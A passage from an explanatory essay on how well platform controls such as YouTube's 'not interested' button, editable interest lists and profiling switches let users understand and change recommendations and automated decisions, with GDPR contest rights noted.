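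The controls that platforms give users can also have little effect. In *Does This Button Work?* (2022), the Mozilla Foundation analysed data from more than 20,000 volunteers who used YouTube. The option to stop recommending a channel prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, and the "not interested" button prevented only 11%. Users would find it hard to notice an effect as weak as the second, since unwanted videos keep arriving for other reasons. YouTube may have improved the buttons since then.

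An editable list of interests gives users both a reason for what they see and a way to change it, so they can test the reason. If Instagram lists "heists" and a user removes it, heist videos should appear less often. If they keep appearing as often as before, the list either omits whatever causes them or has little influence on the feed. This counterfactual test is rough, but it requires no technical knowledge and is more convincing than a stated reason alone.

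Some controls remove much of what users want to keep. Since August 2023, people who switch off their YouTube history and have little earlier history get an almost empty home page. Turning off profiling removes useful recommendations along with unwanted ones, so someone who wants fewer dieting videos may keep the profiled feed to avoid losing the cookery videos they enjoy.

Switching off profiling also doesn't remove influences unrelated to the user. The invented film service could still apply the bonus for its own films to a list ranked by popularity. Users would need to hear about the bonus to know there was something to object to, and they wouldn't learn about it from a reset button.

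Controls are weakest where the harm comes from a single decision. CK could not reset her credit score or switch to a phone company's "unprofiled" assessment. The GDPR instead gives her the right to have a person review the decision and to contest it, but she needs to know the reasons for the decision to use that right well. The woman with the sore back could delete everything the chatbot has saved about her and still get the same advice about ibuprofen. Changing her question would be more useful, and she knows how to change it only because the chatbot gave her a reason.
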